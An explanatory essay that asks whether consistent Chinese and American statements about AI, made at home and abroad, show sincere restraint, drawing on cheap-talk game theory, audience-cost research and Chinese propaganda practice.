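# What Chinese and American leaders say about AI at home and abroad, and whether consistency shows sincere restraint

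## What is being compared, and why might it show what a government intends?

When governments talk about artificial intelligence (AI) at home, they address the citizens, officials, companies and soldiers who will build the technology, pay for it or live with it. Abroad, they address rival governments, allies and bodies such as the United Nations. Foreign-policy analysts have long compared domestic and foreign messages, hoping to learn which statements a government means.

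For AI, the comparison matters most between China and the United States, which lead the field, compete openly and have begun to discuss AI's dangers with each other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Neither government can easily look inside the other's laboratories, so each has to judge the other partly by its words. If either government says abroad that it is willing to hold back, one possible check is whether it says the same at home.

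Message divergence is a difference in substance between what a government tells its home audience and what it tells foreigners on the same matter. Consistency is the absence of such a difference. A consistent message can still be false, since a government can tell everyone the same lie.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint means accepting a limit on developing, deploying or using AI that a government would not otherwise accept. A government that promises to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches shows no restraint if its generals would have insisted on that anyway. Outsiders rarely know what a government would have done otherwise, so they argue about it.

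Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had AI systems that made this easy. Their definition excludes a decision not to build such systems, which the broader one includes. The broader definition suits a comparison of two governments better, because leaders talk about limits on building and deploying AI as well as on using it.

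People often mistake three other things for restraint, most easily concern about safety. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models and to open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also said that they would go on competing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government can sincerely fear an accident and set up a hotline without slowing its development of AI.

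Keeping AI under state control is also different from restraint. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested AI models from ten companies, some Chinese originals and others built on Chinese models. They found none completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion. A rule that a chatbot must keep to the party line severely restricts the company but doesn't restrict the party. An American order that put a private laboratory under the Pentagon would be control in the same sense. Control can become restraint where a licensing rule also delays systems that the government's own ministries want, but there has to be evidence that it does.

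A government may also want its rival to stop, but restraint requires it to limit itself. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which hampers Chinese developers and leaves American ones free to continue. A Chinese call for a worldwide ban on a weapon in which American forces led would likewise aim to stop a rival. A mutual limit counts as restraint if the government would have continued the restricted activity without the deal.

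### The idea under test

Comparing what a government says at home and abroad might show what it intends, because each audience acts on what it hears. Ministries, local officials, investors and firms take their cues from what leaders say at home. A government that has decided to hold back needs them to hold back too, so it has no reason to tell them anything different from what it tells its rival. A government that has decided to race needs engineers, money and public enthusiasm, and would also like its rival to relax. We would therefore expect it to reassure its rival while rallying support at home.

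An early statement of this idea is in testimony to an American commission, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute published as *Hearing on "China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy"* (2011). The witness urged American defence planners to note any gap between what Chinese authorities said at home and abroad, and to ask what the authorities were trying to achieve by it. After China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in January 2007, for instance, its officials blamed their long silence on poor coordination between ministries, but gave that explanation only in media directed at foreigners. In January 2011 China flew its new J-20 fighter for the first time while the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. President Hu Jintao told Gates he had not known about the flight. Chinese domestic media did not report Hu's statement, except for one web portal, which found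 it hard to believe.

Neither episode involved a promise of restraint, and the witness chose both to illustrate an existing belief that China was hiding aggressive aims. Still, both show the pattern the argument predicts, a reassuring account for foreign audiences. They also show that a government's messages can differ because it says nothing at home, which is harder to spot than an outright contradiction.

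Both halves of the argument have flaws, however. A leader who intends to honour a concession may keep quiet about it at home because hardliners would attack him for it. A government that is racing can reassure everybody in public and send its real orders through secret channels. The tougher message is also not always the domestic one. The same witness described Chinese territorial claims that appeared first in media aimed at foreigners, to test what other countries would tolerate. Economists have formally modelled a speaker with two listeners to work out when a second audience helps and when it does harm.

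### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk means statements that carry no direct penalty, whether true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain it in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant called Sally. A firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and it does not know how able she is. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if she is able, and miserable in the demanding one if she is less able. The firm can then believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would get her the job that suits her less.

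Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor performance. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a less able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

A government that promises restraint to a rival looks much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless, because it gains if the rival relaxes, whether or not it means the promise. The comparison is imperfect because both governments would lose from an AI accident or an accidental war, and Farrell and Rabin show that vague talk can carry some information where interests partly overlap. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) reaches a related result for crises between states. In its model, a threatened state can rearm, seek other allies or strike first, and even easily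 made diplomatic statements can then change what it believes about an adversary's intentions. Reassurances may not work as threats do, so this result does not settle how far to believe a promise of restraint.

A costly signal is a statement or act that a government would find too expensive if it did not mean it. Sally's version is a hard degree. If a less able applicant would find the course more trouble than the better job is worth, then holding the degree sets the able one apart, even if neither learned anything useful there. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI:

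- Tying hands: the government makes a public commitment, or votes for one in a multilateral body, and pays later if it breaks its word.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the outset, for example by building large facilities for testing AI.
- Installment costs: it goes on paying, for example by submitting to continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs: it pays up front and may recover the money over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can inspect.

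Public commitments are on that list, so a speech can be a credible signal, but not if nobody will punish the speaker for going back on it. The need for punishment is probably the weakest point in the comparison. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. If they are right, repeating a pledge of restraint at home adds less credibility than one would hope.

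### Which statements count, and how much

Leaders, ministries and newspapers all produce statements about AI, and some commit a government far more than others. For China, Michael Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, sorts sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. He relies on a rule from the China specialist Alice Miller, that the authority of a comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. In rough descending order, the Chinese channels are:

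1. Speeches by the top leaders, above all Xi Jinping, together with formal statements in the name of the party or the government.
2. Official summaries of Politburo study sessions, meetings at which China's top party leaders hear an expert and the general secretary speaks. The public sees only the summary.
3. Party newspapers and journals in Chinese, led by *People's Daily*. An editorial there carries great weight because the paper belongs to the party's Central Committee, as The China Project explained in *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Pieces under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the centre", rank somewhat lower.
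4. Foreign ministry statements, where a formal statement outranks a spokesperson's statement, which in turn outranks an answer at the daily briefing.
5. English-language state media, such as *China Daily* and the English service of the news agency Xinhua.

The ranking of the party press and the foreign ministry is not rigid, and a formal ministry statement surely outweighs a minor newspaper commentary. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreigners often quote, causes more confusion. Many readers suspect that the posts of its former editor, Hu Xijin, matter more than other media voices, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*. It is safer to follow Miller, who considers nothing in *Global Times* authoritative because it is a commercial venture that does not represent its parent, *People's Daily*.

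Swaine's study of Chinese reactions to the Obama administration's "pivot", its shift of military and diplomatic attention towards Asia, shows why sources need to be ranked by authority. Up to mid-2012, only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative items dealt with the pivot explicitly, and the authoritative ones were muted. About a hundred non-authoritative articles also appeared, and they were generally more critical. Anyone who compared a mild foreign ministry answer with an angry newspaper column would have reported a split between the foreign and domestic messages, when much of the difference came from the sources' rank.

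The American order is more a matter of judgement:

1. Remarks and social media posts by the president.
2. Strategy documents, which several departments negotiate and the White House approves.
3. Speeches by cabinet members and other senior officials.
4. Testimony to Congress.
5. Readouts, a readout being a government's own published account of a meeting with another government.
6. Statements at the United Nations.

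A president can contradict a strategy document in a post the same evening, so the top of this list is also its least stable part. Testimony may deserve more attention than its place suggests. Witnesses face hostile questions, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so misleading statements are riskier there than in a speech. China also issues readouts, often through state media. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which reveals very little about what was discussed.

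Any channel can reach audiences both at home and abroad. *People's Daily* is a domestic paper, yet the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that its Zhong Sheng commentaries on tariffs in 2025 cited Americans and American economic history partly to influence debate in the United States. American leaders speak to their voters in English, which Chinese officials can read within minutes. It is therefore harder for an American president than for a Chinese leader to keep a message domestic, although foreigners can also read Chinese summaries on government websites.

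### Inside and outside

China's propaganda system works on a principle called *neiwai youbie*, the "distinction between inside and outside". *External Propaganda*, Bertie Lyhne-Gold's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of party language, traces the principle's use to the years after 1949. The party held that audiences inside and outside China were fundamentally different, and that propaganda for foreigners had to suit their cultures, habits and languages. Domestic and foreign propaganda were once easy to keep apart, since domestic radio stayed within China and foreign-language magazines went abroad. In 1981 the party launched *China Daily* to present official views to foreign readers in the style of a Western newspaper, and a Central Committee circular of 1990 called for propaganda to be targeted more closely by country and region, especially at foreign elites.

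The internet has weakened the division without ending it. Some Chinese scholars were arguing by the 2000s that it no longer made sense, but the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, preserves it in practice. A *People's Daily* commentary acknowledged that the internet had challenged the old thinking but maintained that the distinction would still guide China's foreign communications. External propaganda work also extends to the county level. China Digital Times' *How to Do Propaganda Work for a Foreign Audience* is a translated speech by a party leader in Suixi, a county of about a million people, to the county's own conference on external propaganda.

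Song and Kim (2024) analysed more than 31,000 Chinese state media reports on maritime disputes from 2002 to 2021, and found that reports for international audiences stressed cooperation and peaceful settlement more than those for domestic readers. Mokry (2022) cites work finding that the Chinese text of the government's annual reports presents a modest and inclusive government, while the English text presents a competent and responsible one. She also cites a foreign ministry translator's account of how carefully the translators weigh every word, so the differences are unlikely to come from carelessness.

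Democracies tailor their messages too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 118 million state media articles, treats addressing both citizens and foreigners as a general practice of governments, through outlets ranging from the editorially independent BBC to Russia's RT. Its American sources include Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, which Washington funds to reach listeners abroad. In a smaller example, Swaine notes that by 2012 American officials had largely dropped the word "pivot" because it suggested to Asian governments that Washington might turn away again, though the policy stayed the same.

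That was a change of wording, not message divergence. Much of what *neiwai youbie* produces is also only a change of wording. We should expect differences in emphasis, such as the one Song and Kim found, from Chinese media on almost any subject, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. A difference over whether the government accepts a given limit would count as message divergence.

### Three possible findings

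Once statements of similar rank on the same matter lie side by side, the comparison can come out in three ways.

**Divergence** usually means that a government talks about restraint abroad and racing at home. This gives its rival a reason to discount the message of restraint, though a sincere leader with hawkish critics could send the same mixed messages. A government could also do the reverse, boasting to its rival about a race that it is quietly scaling back.

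**Consistent racing.** The government tells everyone that it intends to win and will accept no limits. It may be honest, but its consistency is not evidence of restraint.

**Consistent restraint.** The government tells its own officials, firms and citizens that it will accept a limit, and tells its rival the same. Only this finding could be evidence of restraint. It is not conclusive, because a government that expects no penalty at home for breaking its word risks little by making the same empty promise to both audiences.

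## When does having two audiences make a government's words believable?

A government that is racing to build AI but repeats a promise of restraint at home hurts itself only if its own side believes the promise and slows down. The usual starting point for working out when this harm makes the promise credible is a small model from *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), built to explain why people make some claims in public and others in private.

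The model has one speaker, who knows which of two states the world is in, and two listeners, who know only how likely each state is. The speaker makes a claim about the state. Each listener then chooses between two actions, one that suits her in state 1 and one that suits her in state 2. A listener's payoff depends only on her own action and the true state.

The speaker cares about both listeners' actions. Four numbers describe how much:

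- v1 and v2 are what the speaker gains when the first listener responds correctly in state 1 and in state 2.
- w1 and w2 are the same for the second listener.

The speaker gets zero when a listener responds wrongly, so a negative number means the speaker would rather that listener respond wrongly. The speaker's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each listener. The claim itself doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it is cheap talk.

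### The conditions for honesty

If the speaker talks privately with the first listener and she believes what she hears, the truth earns the speaker v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2, while a lie earns zero. Honest private talk with her therefore requires v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0. With the second listener, it requires w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0. If either number in a pair is negative, the speaker would lie in that state, and a listener who knows this cannot rely on the claim.

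In public, the speaker has to make the same claim to both listeners. If both believe it, the speaker earns v1 + w1 by telling the truth in state 1 and v2 + w2 by telling it in state 2, and still earns zero by lying. Public honesty therefore requires that v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0. A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative. The reverse does not hold, since a large gain from being honest with one listener can outweigh a small temptation to mislead the other.

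### A government that may or may not be racing

Suppose a government is in one of two states. In state 1, it would hold back on some AI system if its rival did. In state 2, it will race regardless. The rival wants to hold back in state 1 and race in state 2. The home audience (ministries, companies and investors) wants to prepare for a limit in state 1 and go all out in state 2.

The government's payoffs in this example are invented. The rival's correct response is worth 2 to the government in state 1, because both sides then hold back, and −3 in state 2, because a racing government would much rather its rival relaxed. The home audience's correct response is worth 1 to the government in state 1 and 4 in state 2, when it badly needs its own side to hurry.

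A rival can't rely on private assurances. A government that plans to race gets −3 by admitting it and zero by promising restraint, so it makes the same promise a sincere government would. Public assurances are believable because, when the payoffs from both audiences are added, telling the truth gives a sincere government 3 and a racing government 1. If a racing government publicly promised restraint, it would reassure its rival, but its own side would slow down too, and it would get zero instead of 1.

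If the 4 were 2 instead, the sum in state 2 would be −1. The racing government would then prefer to mislead both audiences, so neither could believe its public statements. The home audience would lose too, because it could have learned the truth if the government had spoken to it alone.

Public talk of restraint is informative when a leader would lose more by misleading their own side than they would gain from the rival lowering its guard. This depends heavily on the home audience responding to speeches. If laboratories and budgets go on as before whatever the leader says, misleading them does almost no harm, and the home audience gives the leader little reason to be truthful.

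### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort all the possibilities into five cases. The table gives invented payoffs for each, and in four of them the rival's payoffs are the same as in the example above.

| Case | Rival's correct response (state 1, state 2) | Home audience's correct response | Sums | Who can believe the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | Both, in private and in public |
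| One-sided discipline | 2, −3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | Home audience in private, both in public |
| Subversion | 2, −3 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | Home audience in private, neither in public |
| Mutual discipline | 2, −3 | −1, 4 | 1, 1 | Neither in private, both in public |
| No communication | 2, −3 | 1, −1 | 3, −4 | Neither, in any setting |

Full communication needs a subject on which the government gains from everybody knowing the truth. A warning about a dangerous accident might be one.

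Under mutual discipline, the −1 stands for a government that wants its engineers and investors excited even when it is ready to stop. It always wants its rival to relax and its own side to hurry, so neither can believe what it says in private. But a single public statement cannot encourage both. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

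The home audience can also cause subversion. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement at a summit were public, leaders would play to their voters and only "vacuous posturing" would remain. A private assurance between leaders may then carry information that a speech cannot, so public statements may not always be the better evidence.

The no-communication row matters most for judging consistent messages. In that case, the government wants its own citizens to believe in its restraint even while it races, perhaps because they are frightened of AI. It will promise restraint to both audiences whether or not it means it, so consistent messages are no evidence that it is sincere.

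### Separate channels, and a rival that reads the home press

A government that can send each audience a different message can promise its rival restraint while telling its own side to press on. In the original example, a racing government whose rival believed the promise would get 0 + 4 = 4, instead of the 1 it gets from an honest public statement, so it would gain 3 by sending different messages. But a rival that understands the payoffs will ignore the private promise, and the outcome then depends on how that rival behaves when it has learned nothing.

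If a suspicious rival will race unless someone convinces it otherwise, a sincere government that can speak only in private gets a payoff of 1, all from its home audience. A believable public statement would have brought it 3. A racing government gets 1 either way, so only the sincere one gains from speaking publicly.

If the rival is trusting and holds back unless something alarms it, the positions reverse. The racing government gets a payoff of 4 by speaking privately and 1 by speaking publicly, while the sincere government gets 3 either way. So a government's reluctance to speak openly should worry a trusting rival more than a suspicious one.

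When a rival reads the home press, domestic messages become public. In the original example this helps the rival. Diplomats' assurances are still uninformative, but the government would rather tell its own side the truth than keep the rival calm, so the rival can learn the truth from the newspapers. With the lower home payoff of 2, a government that knows the rival is reading would rather talk of restraint at home too, and nobody can learn the truth from the newspapers. Home statements are therefore most revealing when the government believes that no foreigner is paying attention.

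Having two audiences doesn't make a government's words believable if the real orders go out through secret channels, because the home audience then doesn't act on the statements the rival can read.

### When nobody listens

Whatever the payoffs, the model has an equilibrium in which nobody listens to the government. In an equilibrium, no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour. If the rival ignores every statement, the government gains nothing by telling the truth, so the rival is right to ignore it. Meeting the conditions for honesty therefore makes belief possible but doesn't guarantee it.

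Farrell and Gibbons nonetheless expect the honest equilibrium to prevail where it exists, provided that both listeners would act as though the same state were true if they heard nothing. They expect this because the speaker can point to its own incentives. In the original example, a sincere government could tell a suspicious rival that it gains from being believed if its claim is true and would lose by making the claim falsely. A rival that knows the payoffs would have no grounds to reject this argument.

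However, governments do not know each other's payoffs. In the example, whether a statement is believable depends on whether the home audience's effort is worth 4 or 2 to a racing government. A rival that guesses 2 when the truth is 4 will dismiss an honest statement, and one that guesses 4 when the truth is 2 will believe a false one. Analysts can use the model to see which quantity to estimate, but I doubt that anyone can estimate it with much confidence for either China or the United States.

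A government may also prefer to stay vague even when it could make itself believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for a promotion. Each will stay while she hopes to get it, but the loser will leave once she knows, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing. The same can happen with the mutual-discipline payoffs in the table. Suppose that, with no news, the rival relaxes and the home audience hurries. The government then gets 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2 by staying silent, but only 1 in either state by being honest and believed, so it will avoid a clear public statement whatever its plans are.

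What should we infer when a government could have spoken privately but chose to speak in public? Farrell and Gibbons leave this question open because, with only two possible states of the world, the choice of setting could reveal everything before the speaker said anything. McLean's (2008) master's thesis at Central European University, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, considers three states and shows that a speaker can sometimes do better by letting the choice of setting depend on what it knows. Speaking publicly can therefore be a strategic choice and isn't automatically a sign of sincerity.

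### What happened in the laboratory

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) report what they describe as the first experiment on the model. They ran four sessions with twelve Princeton students in each, 48 in total. In each round a computer tossed a virtual coin and showed the result only to the speaker, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Participants could see the payoff tables, and the computer reshuffled partners and roles every round. They played 18 rounds with one listener and then 20 with two listeners, who both received the same message. Each two-listener game combined two of the one-listener games, so the experimenters could see what adding a listener changed.

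With one listener, speakers told the truth 97% of the time when their interests matched the listener's and 60% of the time when they conflicted. Theory predicts 100% and 50%, since a meaningless message matches a coin toss half the time. The next table gives the results with two listeners. Under one-sided discipline and subversion, the speaker's interests match listener A's and conflict with listener B's.

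| Case | Speaker told the truth | Listener A believed | Listener B believed | Theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 92% | 97% | 17% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 94% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 80% | 22% | 69% | 50% |
| No communication | 56% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

Speakers understood the situation well. Battaglini and Makarov compared each of the five cases with both of its one-listener games, and in all ten comparisons the speakers' honesty changed or stayed the same as the theory predicts. Mutual discipline worked especially well, with speakers telling the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% and 63% in the two private games.

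Listeners followed the theory in eight comparisons out of ten. In one minor exception, trust rose under mutual discipline, but too little to be statistically significant. In the other, under one-sided discipline, listener B believed the speaker 56% of the time in private but only 17% of the time in public, although the speaker was almost always honest in public. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners considered their own conflict with the speaker and overlooked how much the speaker had to lose with listener A.

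Listener B is in the position of the foreign rival. If governments read each other as these students did, a rival could disbelieve a sincere public promise of restraint because it sees only its conflict with the speaker and not how a false promise would hurt the speaker at home.

The students improved with practice. In the games where a listener had to look beyond her own conflict with the speaker, listener B's error rate fell by nearly two percentage points a round. Two governments making rare statements about AI, with no screen afterwards to show who was honest, would learn much more slowly. The participants also knew every payoff and were playing for about $30, so the experiment tests whether people can follow the reasoning rather than whether states do.

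A second experiment gives more cause for doubt. *Cheap talk with two audiences* (Drugov, Hérnan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) also found that speaking in public disciplined the speaker, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory".

### Degrees of restraint

Governments rarely choose between stopping and racing flat out, and *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov 2011) allows for cases in between by letting the state of the world be any number from 0 to 1. The speaker wants each listener to choose an action equal to that number, but each listener wants to choose the number plus a fixed amount, called the listener's bias. In private, the speaker tells each listener as much as if the other did not exist. In public, a speaker who cares equally about both talks as if to a single listener with the average of their biases. In the paper's main example, where every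 number is equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error, no public message can be informative if the average bias is a quarter or more in either direction.

To apply this to AI, let the number be how hard a government will push some technology. The government would like its rival to match its pace, but the rival wants a safety margin and has a bias of +½. The result depends on the home audience:

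- If cautious ministries want to go slower than the government, with a bias of −½, the average is zero. Neither audience would learn anything in private, yet the government can tell both the whole truth in public.
- If the home audience wants exactly what the government wants, the average is ¼. It would learn everything in private, but public talk conveys nothing.
- If the home audience is full of enthusiasts who would overshoot by ½, the average is ½, and no one learns anything in either setting.

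A government is easier to believe abroad when its home audience needs urging to act. If that audience is hawkish and needs restraining, the government has a reason to play down its plans both at home and abroad, so matching messages are weak evidence that it is sincere.

Biases between these extremes allow honest but coarse talk. With biases of 0 and ¼, the most informative public statement reveals only whether the number is above or below three-quarters. The speaker can do slightly better by announcing "low" or "high" in public and then, if the number is high, telling the unbiased listener the exact number in private. This reduces the speaker's average loss to 0.129, compared with 0.135 for public talk alone and 0.146 for private talk alone. The public announcement helps because the speaker can no longer tell one listener "low" and the other "high". Similarly, a vague public commitment on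 AI can limit what a government is able to claim in confidential talks.

### When publicity silences both conversations

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, speaking publicly can never destroy honest talk with both listeners at once. McLean's thesis shows that this outcome, called mutual subversion, can occur when there are three possible states of the world, because the speaker can then truthfully reveal one state without revealing which of the other two holds.

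In McLean's example, an organiser seeks money for one of three projects. One sponsor loves project 1, accepts project 2 and would sabotage project 3. The other loves project 3, accepts project 2 and would sabotage project 1. In private, the organiser can truthfully tell each sponsor when the project is the one that sponsor loves, and stay vague otherwise. If she speaks to both together, announcing project 1 or 3 pleases one sponsor but provokes the other. Even project 2 may not be worth announcing, depending on what each sponsor does when the organiser stays vague.

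A government could face the same difficulty if a rival would welcome a limit on AI but hawkish legislators would fight it. It might give each a true but partial account in private and say nothing of substance in public. The two accounts would differ, but neither would contain a lie.

*Going Public* (2026) models a principal who needs a collective decision from several agents, and proves that public messages can achieve every outcome that private ones can. In that setting, the greater credibility of public messages outweighs the greater flexibility of private ones. The result does not carry over directly to a government addressing a rival and a home audience, because those two audiences do not make a decision together.

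In *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears and mutual subversion becomes possible when the speaker can back a statement with certified evidence. For AI, such evidence would be something like inspectors' reports on data centres. Governments that could exchange these reports would have less need for a second audience to make their words believable, and publishing the reports might prevent some disclosures that would have been made in private.

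## What does it cost a government to say one thing at home and another abroad?

In the two-audience model, a government that misleads its own side suffers because its engineers and ministries act on the wrong information. In practice, voters or party elites may also punish a leader who backs down from a public commitment, and foreign governments may stop believing one who contradicts himself. Being consistent is also risky, because a leader who tells hawks at home about the limits he is offering a rival may lose their support. That risk is a large part of the temptation to send two messages.

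| Price | Who has to notice | Who can punish, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Backing down from a public commitment | The home public, legislators, party elites | Voters at elections; legislators through hearings and budgets; elites by withdrawing support |
| Losing credibility abroad | Foreign officials who follow both messages | Rival governments, by discounting later promises or refusing deals |
| Telling hawks that limits are needed | Hawks at home, who hear it directly | Hawkish politicians, officers and commentators, by attacking the leader |

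Political scientists have mostly studied the harm to governments that back down, usually from threats to fight in military crises. Their findings apply only partly to a promise to hold back on AI.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses the disputed territory and also suffers an audience cost, the political damage from publicly committing to something and then retreating. The audience cost grows as the public confrontation goes on, while the territorial loss stays the same.

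Suppose war is worth −10 to a leader and losing the territory is worth −4, so the leader would rather give way. After weeks of televised threats, giving way also brings an audience cost of 7. It is now worth −11, and the leader would rather fight. An opponent who understands this will concede. If both leaders reach that point before either learns how determined the other is, they fight a war that neither wanted at the start. Fearon concluded that governments accountable to a home audience, especially democracies, tend to win such contests because they face larger audience costs if they back down from a threat.

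Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, later distinguished two of the costly signals described earlier, tying hands and sinking costs. Audience costs tie a leader's hands because the leader incurs them only by failing to follow through, whereas mobilising troops sinks costs because it costs money immediately.

Audience costs and sunk costs affect promises of restraint differently. Suppose a government promises to keep some AI system out of its armed forces and would gain 6 by breaking its word. An audience cost of 8 gives it a reason to keep the promise, but an audience cost of 4 does not. Money it has already spent on testing facilities doesn't affect that choice, because the money is gone either way. That spending can only give a rival evidence about the government's motives.

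Audience costs are the penalties leaders face when their actions don't match their earlier words. A leader who only tells two audiences different things has not yet created that mismatch, and the difference can make it easier to break a promise to one of them. A president who promises Beijing restraint on AI and promises American voters victory can then race without breaking the promise to voters. If the president had promised voters restraint too, at least some of them would have grounds for complaint.

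### Do voters punish empty words?

The political scientist Michael Tomz tested audience costs on Americans in an experiment published in 2007. Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen repeated it in China in 2014 with 3,261 adults. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) compares the American and Chinese results.

Respondents read that one country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. The descriptions varied at random in whether the attacker was a democracy or a dictatorship, why it attacked, how strong its army was, and whether its victory would hurt the respondent's own country. Some respondents then read that their government had stayed out, while others read that it had threatened, displayed or used force and then backed down. All of them said whether they approved. Because the versions were assigned at random, the extra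 disapproval for backing down, compared with staying out, measures the audience cost.

| What the government did before backing down | Extra disapproval, United States | Extra disapproval, China |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 16 points | 12 points |
| Displayed force | 16 points | 7.5 points |
| Used force, no casualties of its own | 23 points | 6.8 points |
| Used force, with casualties | 32 points | 13 points |

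The American figures fit Fearon's assumption that the cost of backing down rises with escalation, but the Chinese figures don't. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gave its government some credit for showing strength. Most of the Americans who disliked an empty verbal threat moved from approval to disapproval, while in China most of the movement came from people who would otherwise have been neutral.

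A loss of 16 points means little unless we know how much the alternative would have hurt the president. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist without comparing them with the political cost of going to war. They ran two survey experiments to measure a president's approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. Any poll about AI would have the same gap, because voters may dislike a broken promise of restraint and still reward the president who broke it if the country comes out ahead.

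### What historians found

Surveys measure how people say they would react. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that audience costs had affected real leaders.

One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case in which a threat created a commitment the government did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and they kept excuses ready. They could say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that some minor measure had already carried out the threat, or that the response would come later. Promises about AI leave at least as much room for such excuses. A leader who has pledged "responsible" development, or a ban on systems that nobody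 has defined, will rarely face a clear accusation of breaking the pledge.

The public also cares more about what a policy achieves than whether it matches an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few cases with any sign of audience costs involved publics that were already hawkish and had often pushed for the threat, so it is hard to tell whether the public punished leaders for contradicting themselves or for defying its opinion. On this evidence, a promise of restraint binds a leader mainly where many people want restraint anyway.

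The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*, he analysed a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs in any of them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy announced the blockade on television, which under the theory should have convinced Khrushchev that Kennedy would find it hard to back down. But Trachtenberg concluded that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account.

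Defenders of the theory reply that historical crises are a biased sample. Leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing don't bluff, and opponents who know this may concede before a crisis begins, so the strongest audience costs don't show up in the historical record. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test against events. The experiments and the histories can both be right, because people dislike empty words when someone points them out, and experienced politicians seldom let themselves be exposed that way.

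### Does the mechanism work in China?

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so voters cannot punish them at the polls. Jessica Weeks, whose work Li and Chen build on, argued in 2008 that autocracies can still generate audience costs if some group at home can punish the leader, that group dislikes seeing the leader back down, and outsiders can see that both are true.

Li and Chen's results support the claim that Chinese citizens dislike backing down. Because the invasion story suits American history better than Chinese history, they ran a third survey in 2015, in which 2,114 people read about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised troops and sent none than when it stayed out from the start, and 10 points higher when it sent troops and then withdrew them. Disapproval did not change significantly when China kept its promise.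 Among those who disapproved of backing down, 62% said their reason was the damage to China's international reputation and credibility.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. In the first survey, just over half of those who disapproved said they would forward relevant posts online. Li and Chen argue that the government has reason to worry about this, because online anger can lead to street protest. Members of the Communist Party penalised backing down less than non-members did (6.3 points against 11), although party insiders are best placed to hold leaders to account. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole.

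Chinese leaders sometimes make domestic pressure visible on purpose. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that nationalist demonstrations serve as signals because they are risky to allow and damaging to suppress. Letting crowds gather against a foreign country shows that the government would face a backlash at home if it conceded, while stopping them shows that it wants room to compromise. The nearest equivalent for AI might be whether censors let nationalist commentators attack a proposed limit on it.

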